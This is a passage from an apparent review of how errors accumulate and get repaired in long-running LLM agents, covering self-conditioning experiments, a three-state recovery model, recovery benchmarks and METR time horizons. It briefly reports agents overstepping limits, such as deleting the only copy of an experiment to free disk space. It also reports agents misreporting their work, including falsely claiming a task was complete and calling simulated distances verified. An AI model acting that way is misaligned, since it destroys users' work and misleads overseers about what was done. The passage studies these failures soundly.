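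Artificial mistakes may also differ from a model's own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The training brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors than the inserted ones, and often repeated the original mistake after noticing it. The study tested training, so it doesn't contradict the running-sum result, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from inserted errors to a model's own.

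### Models that reason before answering

*Thinking models* are trained to write out reasoning before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with thinking switched on in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong.

They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to favor getting the right answer over continuing the text in the most likely way. Or the models may have benefited because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which makes each new turn more independent of the previous ones.

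The second reason can't fully explain why thinking and non-thinking models differ. Once the reasoning from earlier turns is removed, both see the same kind of history, a list of words and bare totals. The reasoning at the current turn, or the training behind it, must also contribute.

Removing old reasoning could, however, explain why thinking models did better than ordinary models that were asked to reason step by step. Sinha and colleagues had to keep the ordinary models' earlier reasoning in the prompt, because the models stopped reasoning without it. Changing only the answers would have made them contradict that reasoning, so the researchers used a program to generate faulty reasoning. The Gemma3 models still became less accurate as the share of errors rose.

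A better test would give one thinking model the same wrong replies twice, once with the faulty reasoning that led to them and once without it. Without such a test, we don't know whether thinking would protect an agent from its earlier mistakes when its plans and notes stay in its prompt.

The running-sum task may also make earlier mistakes unusually easy to ignore. All the words remain in the prompt, so a model can recompute the total from the beginning. Sinha and colleagues report that the thinking models didn't refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning. An agent that has changed the wrong file can't start over as easily, because its edit is still there.

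Asking models to check themselves helped less. At each turn, the researchers told the model to verify its previous total and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models, reasoning step by step, did better at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

#### How far a model can get in one turn

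In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These results are from 2025, and the four models tested with reasoning have since had successors.

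A model that adds 2,176 numbers in one turn may write a very long text, with each part building on the earlier ones. GPT-5's result therefore suggests that exposure bias needn't prevent a model from working reliably over long stretches of its own output. But the test scores only the final total, so it can't distinguish a model that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes them more often and corrects them.

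### Repeating a mistake and making a new one

An earlier mistake can affect a model in two ways, which require different measurements. The model may carry a wrong value forward while doing everything else correctly, or it may become more likely to make new mistakes. The running-sum experiment measures new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides a clear example of a model carrying a wrong value forward.

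Serval gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a series of 400 simple records. For each record, the model had to write its position in the series, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stayed in the history, as they would in an agent's prompt. The model never lost count in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result.

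Serval then planted a mistake by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, at about step 100. When he checked 16 to 20 steps later, the count was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. The model kept adding one at each step, so it repeated the planted error without making new ones. When he put a reminder of the correct count before every later message, the model returned to the right value within one or two steps in all 20 runs.

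The same study shows that the error rate can rise for reasons other than self-conditioning. A block of irrelevant text before each record made the model lose count in every run, although the text contained none of the model's mistakes. The model rarely recovered, and on one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 replies had the wrong count.

The hazard of a first mistake in recognising duplicates also rose, from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. But recognising duplicates became harder during the run, because the model had more codes to compare and some had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed duplicates no more often late in the run than early.

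These results show that errors needn't accumulate just because a model reads its own replies hundreds of times. They aren't a failed replication of Sinha and colleagues, because adding one to a visible number is much easier than their task of looking up a number and adding it to a total. Serval tested only one small model in the planted-error experiment, so stronger models may behave differently.

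#### Earlier answers to the same problem

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that newer and larger models also repeat their mistakes. The researchers put one or more wrong answers to a problem into the conversation as the model's own replies, then posed the problem again. They also tested wrong answers suggested by the user. For GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the ten models tested, they report that performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. In tests of small open models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

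This is good causal evidence that a wrong answer in the conversation makes a right one less likely. It also raises doubts about whether thinking always prevents such effects, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The experiment differs from the running sum, though, because the model can fail by repeating the old answer, while each turn of the running sum requires a new calculation.

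Models sometimes recover from a planted error without help. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. An automated judge classified 27.8% of the continuations as carrying the error through to a wrong final answer, 26.9% as correcting it, and 45.3% as reaching the right answer without an explicit correction. Under a simpler set of rules, the share of wrong answers was 43.0%, so the exact figures depend on how the continuations are classified. The sample also favours recovery, because it includes only problems the model could already solve.

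#### Repeating a failed action

Some agents repeat an action even after the environment has reported that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) separates two possible causes of this in small language models. The model may misunderstand the error message, or the presence of the failed call in the prompt may make the model more likely to produce it again. A clearer error message could help with the first problem, but the second would require removing the failed call from the prompt or preventing the model from repeating it.

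In self-conditioning generally, a model can copy a mistake without having judged it correct. Pointing out the mistake might not reduce the copying, because the explanation usually quotes the text that the model should avoid.

### Mistakes or difficult tasks?

In agents' logs, one mistake often follows another. The first may cause the second, but a task's hidden difficulty can also produce this pattern. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) similarly argues that a decline in success rates with task length is evidence about how an agent performs in use, but doesn't identify the mechanism. The paper proposes using performance on short tasks to predict performance on matched long ones in advance, then comparing the prediction with the result.

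*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how task difficulty can badly distort evaluations of failure predictors. An agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at a task the same risk score, based on that task's failure rate, ranks a random failure above a random success 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But it uses no information about the agent's actions, and it can't distinguish failures from successes on the same task.

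The running-sum study's evidence from realistic tasks has this problem. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures on three agent benchmarks for cases in which earlier mistakes seemed to lead to later ones. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct is subjective. They also didn't compare the failures with successful runs of the same tasks, so these figures can't show how often the earlier mistakes made the later ones more likely.

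Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sample of failed runs. In 74 of 95 runs, the agent kept an erroneous belief or other faulty state and used it again. In 68 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agent acted on this evidence in only seven. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its annotations.

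#### Repeated runs of the same task

A fairer comparison is between attempts by the same model at the same task. Lee (2026) made this comparison in *Capable but Unreliable*, using Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks involving software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Twenty-two models attempted each task three times, and Lee focused on the 515 combinations of model and task where some attempts succeeded and others failed.

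For each task, Lee identified the tools that appeared in more than half of successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool counted as off course. The probability that the next call was off course was 22.7 percentage points higher after an off-course call than after an on-course one, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate comes from 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls and adjusts for each run's overall tendency to go off course.

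This association is strong, but it doesn't measure whether errors cause more errors. An off-course call may be sensible. An agent that uses an unusual tool to read five documents will make five off-course calls in a row, although it made only one unusual choice. Adjusting for each run's average doesn't remove this kind of clustering.

The association was also nearly as strong in successful runs, at 20.7 points, as in failed ones, at 24.7. If each call depended only on the one before it, the effect would fade quickly. An off-course call would raise the risk of being off course by 22.7 points at the next call, 5.2 points at the second and 1.2 points at the third. Something more lasting, such as a false belief in the prompt, would have to keep a run off course.

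Lee also compared whole successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. The successful runs used a set of tools slightly closer to the usual one, by an average of 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical sets. There was no clear difference in the first half of the runs. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually and that failures don't usually result from one early wrong turn.

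That conclusion is doubtful because the measure records only the names of the tools. In the earlier example of the payment program, the agent searched, opened, edited and tested files just as a successful agent would, but with the wrong file, so the measure would miss its mistake at step 3. Wang and colleagues looked at the content of each run and placed the typical origin of the failure much earlier, about 18% of the way through. A late change of tools could therefore result from an early mistake, as an agent that can't finish the task starts trying other things.

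Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that other early warning signs were weak too. When they compared runs of the same task by the same model, monitors used early in the runs ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one only 50% to 55% of the time, where 50% is chance. Prediction improved later in the runs.

Comparing repeated runs rules out differences between tasks and models, but Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could still cause both unusual tool choices and failure. To address this, Lee proposes copying a run at the point where it seems to have gone off course, letting one copy continue unchanged, and steering the other back towards the usual tools. Since both copies would share the same history up to that point, a consistent difference in their success rates over many pairs would show the effect of steering.

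## Errors an agent can undo and errors it cannot

Under strict success, recovery makes no difference because the first wrong step fails the run. But most users care about the end state, so for them success on long tasks depends on how many errors the agent repairs and how many cannot be undone.

### What makes an error absorbing

An error is absorbing if the run can no longer succeed after it. Whether an error is absorbing depends on what counts as success, how much of the budget remains, and who has to make the repair. At any point in a run, let V be the highest probability of success that any choice of actions could achieve with the remaining budget, and let v be the probability that this agent succeeds. An error is *absorbing in the world* if it reduces V from a positive value to zero. It is *absorbing for the agent* if it reduces v to zero or a negligible value. Since v can't exceed V,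 an error that is absorbing in the world is also absorbing for the agent. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent may never make a repair that is still possible.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier by Friday and sends the money to the wrong account. It can't unsend the money, but it may be able to get a refund and pay the right supplier in time. The error is absorbing only if it can't. If the task also forbids payments to unapproved accounts, the error is absorbing as soon as the payment is made. Trying to repair an error can also cause an error of this kind. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that retries pays twice. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

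A wrong belief is different if the agent can check it. An agent that has copied figures from the wrong year can reopen the file and correct them, so the error isn't absorbing in the world until the agent declares the task finished and the run ends. But if the agent was never going to look at the file again, the error was absorbing for the agent from the start.

A loop is absorbing only if the agent can't leave it in time. Suppose an agent keeps repeating a failed search and has a 2% chance at each step of trying something else. Without a step limit, it would eventually get out. With 50 steps left, its chance of getting out is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, and with 10 steps left, 18%. After getting out, it still needs enough steps to do the rest of the task.

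Once an agent has used up its step budget, it can take no further action to recover. This can happen even if no step was wrong, because the task may need more steps than the agent was allowed. The budget also determines whether the agent can undo earlier errors. A mistake that takes 20 steps to undo is repairable with 30 steps left but not with 10.

An action can also be irreversible without being absorbing. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and destroyed weeks of computation. The benchmark still scored the run as solved because it checked only the project. Two language models judged the runs in the study. One flagged an irreversible, destructive action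 in 3 solved runs, and the other flagged one in 14.

Noticing a mistake may not be enough to repair it. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising a decision in an agent's context doesn't reverse what the agent has already done to the environment.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues model recovery with three states that a run can be in. A *clean* run contains no error that still matters. A *contaminated* run contains an error the agent could still repair. A *failed* run can no longer succeed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b.

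| State now | Clean at the next step | Contaminated at the next step | Failed at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next table shows what happens as the recovery rate r rises, with q = 3%, b = 5% and every run starting clean. These values of q and b are illustrative, not measured. Wang and colleagues give rounded results for r = 0 and r = 25%, and the other rows follow from the same model.

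| Recovery rate r | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Long-run hazard of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 5% | 3.00% |
| 5% | 31% | 23% | 1.28% |
| 10% | 44% | 36% | 0.88% |
| 25% | 64% | 58% | 0.46% |
| 50% | 77% | 73% | 0.26% |

If a run that ends contaminated delivers a wrong result, the end-state success rate is the share of runs that end clean. Strict success is 0.97^100, or 5%, in every row. Even a low recovery rate prevents many failures. Raising the rate, r, from 0 to 5% prevents about as many failures in 100 steps as raising it from 10% to 25%.

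#### The long-run hazard

The hazard rate of failure settles at a constant value, m, which we can derive from q, r and b. Let x be the contaminated share of the runs that haven't failed. Only contaminated runs can fail at the next step, so the hazard is bx. After that step, the contaminated runs make up (1 − x)q + x(1 − r − b) of the runs we started with, and all the surviving runs together make up 1 − m. Once the contaminated share has stopped changing,

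(1 − x)q + x(1 − r − b) = x(1 − m).

Substituting x = m/b and rearranging gives

m² − (q + r + b)m + qb = 0.

The smaller solution applies to runs that start clean. When m is small, m² is negligible, and

m ≈ qb/(q + r + b).

At r = 25%, the approximation gives 0.45%, close to the exact 0.46%. Without recovery it is poor, giving 1.9% instead of 3%.

A contaminated run eventually fails with probability b/(r + b), unless the task ends first. Therefore, if errors are rare, the hazard is roughly q × b/(r + b), the rate of new errors times the share that the agent never repairs. Halving the error rate roughly halves the hazard. When r is much larger than b, doubling the recovery rate has about the same effect.

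Recovery slows the decay, but the decay is still geometric. If q and b are above zero, m is too. At r = 25%, 64% of runs survive 100 steps, 40% survive 200 and only 1% survive 1,000. Even if r were 95% and b were 5%, so that every contaminated run either recovered or failed at the next step, only 23% would survive 1,000 steps.

If no error can ruin a run (b = 0), the share of clean runs instead levels off at r/(q + r), however long the task. At r = 25%, this is 89%. With b = 0, the model has only the two states that Miranda proposed for testing LeCun's argument.

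In the three-state model, the hazard also rises even though the agent never gets worse. Without recovery, it rises from 0.15% at step 2 to 1.1% at step 11 and 2.8% at step 101, because a growing share of the surviving runs is contaminated. A survival curve that gets steeper may therefore reflect a delay between errors and failures.

Real recovery rates are unlikely to be constant. An error may get harder to undo as later work builds on it, and a run near the end of its budget has less time for repairs. The model also treats a run with one error the same as a run with ten. The rate r combines two abilities, since an agent usually has to notice an error before it can repair it. If it notices 10% of existing errors per step and can repair half of those, r is 5%.

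### Why failed runs can't give the recovery rate

Agents seem to hardly ever recover from errors, judging by the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. Most of the logs contained evidence of the error, but agents rarely acted on it. They usually didn't mention it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One agent that was supposed to verify distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

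In 34 runs, the agent responded to the error, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in a different form.

Few of these errors had irreversible effects in the world. In 92 of the runs, no action affected a shared or third-party system. Most of the agents probably could have repaired their mistakes but didn't.

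But these figures don't measure how often agents recover. The annotators had to record the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. An error that a response had completely removed would not have qualified, so the finding that no response removed the error is nearly true by definition.

The same runs contain signs of recovery. Human labellers had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them. In 11 of those, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later in the run than the labellers did. In most of the 11, the agents had repaired the mistake the labellers marked, and a different mistake caused the failure.

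A sample like this can leave out many repairs. With r = 25% and b = 5%, agents repair five of every six errors, so a run that continues until it fails contains, on average, five repaired errors and one fatal one. Anyone who records only the fatal error in each run will conclude that the agent never recovers.

The labels are also uncertain, because a language model produced them. When Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs, the best model's choice matched the human label exactly in only 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of terminal-task runs. Wang and colleagues gave their annotator a detailed protocol, and its choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. The two sets of labels measure slightly different things, so some disagreement is expected.

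Errors may also generally begin later than they did in this sample, where the median error began 18% of the way through a run. In the failed software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues released, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median run had 23 steps. In the terminal tasks, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps.

### Runs that succeed after a mistake

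Estimating recovery requires a sample that includes runs that went wrong and still succeeded. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 solved and unsolved runs for the study in which they released the TRAVERSE benchmark. Most came from TerminalBench, where an agent works in a command-line terminal, and the rest came from software engineering and bioinformatics. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

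The study counts a step as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, changed the state of the task, and led away from any path to a solution. It explicitly allows a later step to offset a mistake, and it counts a run as recovered if the agent goes on to solve the task. Mistakes are therefore not always absorbing, meaning impossible to recover from, although the third condition, taken literally, nearly implies that they are.

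By this standard, agents recovered in 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake. This figure excludes 588 runs that failed without one. If all of these contained errors the agent never repaired, the recovery rate would fall to about 20%.

The rate also varied widely between tasks. Agents solved 72% of the software engineering tasks where they had made a mistake, but only 19% of the terminal tasks. In the three-state model, if each run made only one error, r would be about 2.6 times b in software engineering and about a quarter of b in the terminal tasks. These results don't determine r and b separately.

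Agents noticed their first mistake unprompted, with nothing visibly broken, in only about one run in seven, according to the language models that judged this part of the study. Agents more often noticed it after an error message.

In software engineering, agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases yet solved 72% of the tasks, so at least 48% of the runs succeeded without the agent ever acknowledging its mistake. An agent can fix a failing test without realising which of its earlier decisions was wrong. Some of the mistakes may also have been less serious than the annotators thought.

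Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. In software tasks, tests reveal errors and confirm repairs. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed in many other ways, including difficulty. Terminals also print plenty of error messages, though they often lack a test of whether the whole task is done. The researchers describe their findings on recovery as directional, and their paper is still a draft, with placeholders for some analyses.

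#### A correct step may not undo an error

In the same study, the next step in software engineering tasks was wrong 3.0% of the time after a right step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Difficult tasks may account for part of these differences.

In software engineering, almost 60% of the steps that followed a wrong step were right, but this doesn't necessarily mean that agents recover quickly. A step can be right given what the agent knows and still leave the earlier error in place. After the agent in the time-limit example misread the file name, it sensibly edited and tested the wrong file. In the terminal and software engineering tasks together, about 84% of failed runs ended on a step that the annotators considered correct. The recovery rate r has to describe the state of the whole task, which may not be clear from the label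 on the latest step.

#### Repeated edits in SWE-agent

In SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, GPT-4 eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its file edits, including those that worked immediately, according to Wang and colleagues. After a failed edit, it eventually succeeded only 57.2% of the time. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of first attempts failed.

Difficult edits fail more often at the first attempt and are also harder to complete later, so the drop doesn't show that failure made GPT-4 worse at editing. The same two percentages would also result if all edits were equally difficult and the agent gave up after 37% of its failed attempts but otherwise did as well as before.

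### Errors without an error message

Whether an agent recovers from an error seems to depend heavily on whether the environment reports the error. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival world, found that most configurations eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. Without an error signal, agents struggled to prepare for multi-stage tasks. They also forgot details they had read earlier and missed small steps at the end of a long repetitive job, especially when no counter tracked those steps.

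An experiment cited by Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error more directly by planting faults in the tools that agents used. Agents pointed out the fault in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error openly, but in only 59% when it returned a wrong but believable value. The lower rate is still much higher than the one in seven from TRAVERSE. Agents may question a tool's wrong values more readily than their own decisions, although the two studies used different tasks and definitions.

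In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business introduced in 2025, an unnoticed error can persist. According to Wang and colleagues, runs in the original study derailed after a model misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so lost text can't fully explain them. An agent can reread a delivery schedule, so at first it can correct a misreading. But if it waits for goods that aren't coming while its costs continue, it may run out of money before it checks.

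### Restarting agents from their own errors

Another way to measure recovery is to put an agent back into a state it reached by mistake. Hu, Li and colleagues did this in *CUA-Recovery* (2026) with agents that operate a desktop computer, most of them through both the screen and the command line. They combined shorter tasks into workflows where the result of one task became an input to another. They knew the correct value at each stage, so they could trace a failure to the action that caused it.

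In one of these failures, a user asked for his usual order from a restaurant. The agent, Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 but kept going, and at step 43 it falsely reported that it had completed the task. Such delays were common. The median error became evident 17 steps after it occurred, and 60% of the errors that became evident did so at the last step.

The researchers took 619 failed runs and repaired any unrelated mistakes made before the decisive error. They then restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after that error. The agent received the task and its own earlier history, with no warning that anything was wrong, and could take up to 100 more steps. It had three attempts from each state. The ranges in the table cover the six delays.

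| Agent | Noticed the error | Completed the task in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

These rates are low, especially since the agents had three attempts at each state. If GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once from 25.5% of the states, its success rate per attempt was between 8.5% and 25.5%.

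The experiment still selects for errors that are hard to repair. Hu and colleagues define the root cause of a failure as an action the agent did not undo. If an agent corrected a mistake in its original run, that mistake isn't in the sample, so the results probably underestimate how often agents recover from errors in general.

The tasks were also difficult. The paper contrasts Kimi-K3's poor recovery with its 66.9% success rate on the original short tasks, measured over three attempts. But the median workflow combined three of those tasks, and an agent with a 66.9% chance on each would complete all three only 30% of the time. The researchers could have separated the effect of the error from the difficulty of the remaining work by also restarting each agent just before the error.

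Noticing an error seemed to help only slightly. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent noticed the error and 12.2% in the others. Both rates are for single attempts, so it is puzzling that they are higher than the average rate of success in at least one of three attempts, which was roughly 7%. The paper may have used a different test of success for this comparison. The comparison also doesn't show that noticing an error causes success, because an agent may be more likely to notice an error on an easier task.

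It is equally hard to tell whether errors become more difficult to repair with time. The success rates don't fall steadily as the delay increases, but the later rates come from a different selection of runs, because the number of available states drops from 602 immediately after the error to 231 after 25 steps.

Training can raise the recovery rate. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, which raised the share of its own errors that it noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%. An equal amount of training on successful runs raised this share only to 23.6%. The model's ability to repair errors improved much less. Starting immediately after an error, it completed the task 4.7% of the time, up from 1.2% before the training. Starting 20 or more steps after the error, it never completed the task, either before or after the training.

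### Planting errors in successful runs

Starting from successful runs avoids selecting for failures. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs of desktop agents and kept only those that succeeded every time they replayed the actions. They stopped each run partway through and had another policy take one or five actions that led the run off course. The agent then had up to ten steps to recover. After that, the researchers replayed the remaining actions from the original run to see whether they still completed the task.

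This procedure can detect hidden damage, because the replay may fail if the agent restores the screen but leaves a changed setting behind. The researchers also required the screen to match.

When the agents simply continued with the task, they rarely returned to the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. Asking the agents to restore the earlier state and showing them what it looked like raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points, so they could undo some errors that they normally left alone. But in practice, someone would first have to notice the error and identify a good state to return to.

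The recovery rate without instructions is not the same quantity as r in the three-state model. An agent that opens the wrong menu may be able to finish the task another way without closing it. Bang and colleagues would count this as a failure to recover, because the original actions no longer work from the new state. Their measure therefore underestimates recovery when agents can succeed by another route.

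Planted errors may also be easier to notice than an agent's own. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones. This difference would bias results from planted errors towards optimism, while the requirement to return to the earlier state biases them towards pessimism. We don't know which effect is larger.

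An unsuccessful attempt to recover can make matters worse. Bang and colleagues also added explicit recovery to complete runs of four agents:

| Agent | Success without explicit recovery | Success with explicit recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Each figure is an average of only two benchmark runs, and most of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. But the reported failures make the harm plausible. In one case, the recovery step left a terminal window covering the font menu, and the agent carried on as if the menu were still open. In the three-state model, a recovery attempt like this raises b, the risk of failure, instead of r, the recovery rate.

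### When the design rules out recovery

How developers divide a task can also determine whether an agent can recover. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied puzzles that a model solves in many small steps, with the overall strategy supplied. Splitting the work into steps made the model more stable. But when they took this to the extreme and handled each step in isolation, they found what they call a "no-recovery bottleneck", where the model consistently made mistakes at a few hard steps and could not undo them.

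One of the puzzles was Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces must swap places along a row. In the usual version, pieces can't move backwards, so a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The model therefore has to catch such a move before making it.

An average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 99 of 100 steps are always right and one is always wrong. The average error rate is 1%, so the geometric formula predicts that 37% of runs will succeed, but every run fails. Repeating that step doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

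Pushkin and Abbé had the model look a few steps ahead and combined the results of overlapping attempts, so it kept enough context to correct errors. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping up to size 13, while it failed beyond size 11 when each step was fully isolated. If size means the number of pieces in each group, as is usual, the method raised the longest solution from 143 moves to 195.

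## Success measured against human working time

Studies of recovery need a definition of a step, and most cover only a few kinds of task. METR, the evaluation organisation that reported the seven-month doubling, does not count steps. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures how an agent's success rate falls as that time grows. Several analysts have used its results to test whether success decays geometrically on more realistic work.

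### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's current results page, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks under conditions similar to the agents'. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. The shortest tasks take about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

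An agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. Put another way, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has even odds on a two-hour task and odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, on a four-hour task. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

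T_p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR calculates both its published horizons from this one curve, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an employee's work, because the contractors came to each task with little context, and someone who already knew the project would probably have finished sooner.

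### Recent figures

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. This estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Leaving out the 34 public tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public tasks in AI research. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

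Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached roughly 16 hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It presents evaluations relevant to AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human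 about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

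S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life. This is the geometric formula with human minutes in place of steps. An agent should complete 25% of tasks twice as long as its half-life and 12.5% of tasks three times as long.

The ratios between horizons are therefore the same as in the geometric model. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord combined these ratios with the seven-month doubling time, which implies that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

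Ord fitted an exponential curve to METR's results for six agents. It fit better than METR's logistic curve for some agents and worse for others, and he judged the two roughly equal overall. He preferred the exponential as a starting assumption because it has only one parameter, but he made no formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Given the 59-minute horizon, the exponential curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is well within the margin of error.

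He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance on Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right. METR's data can't be used to test this example directly, because METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

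Human success seemed to fall more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. He also noted that the human results pooled people of different abilities, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

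### Hamilton's Weibull curve

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k).

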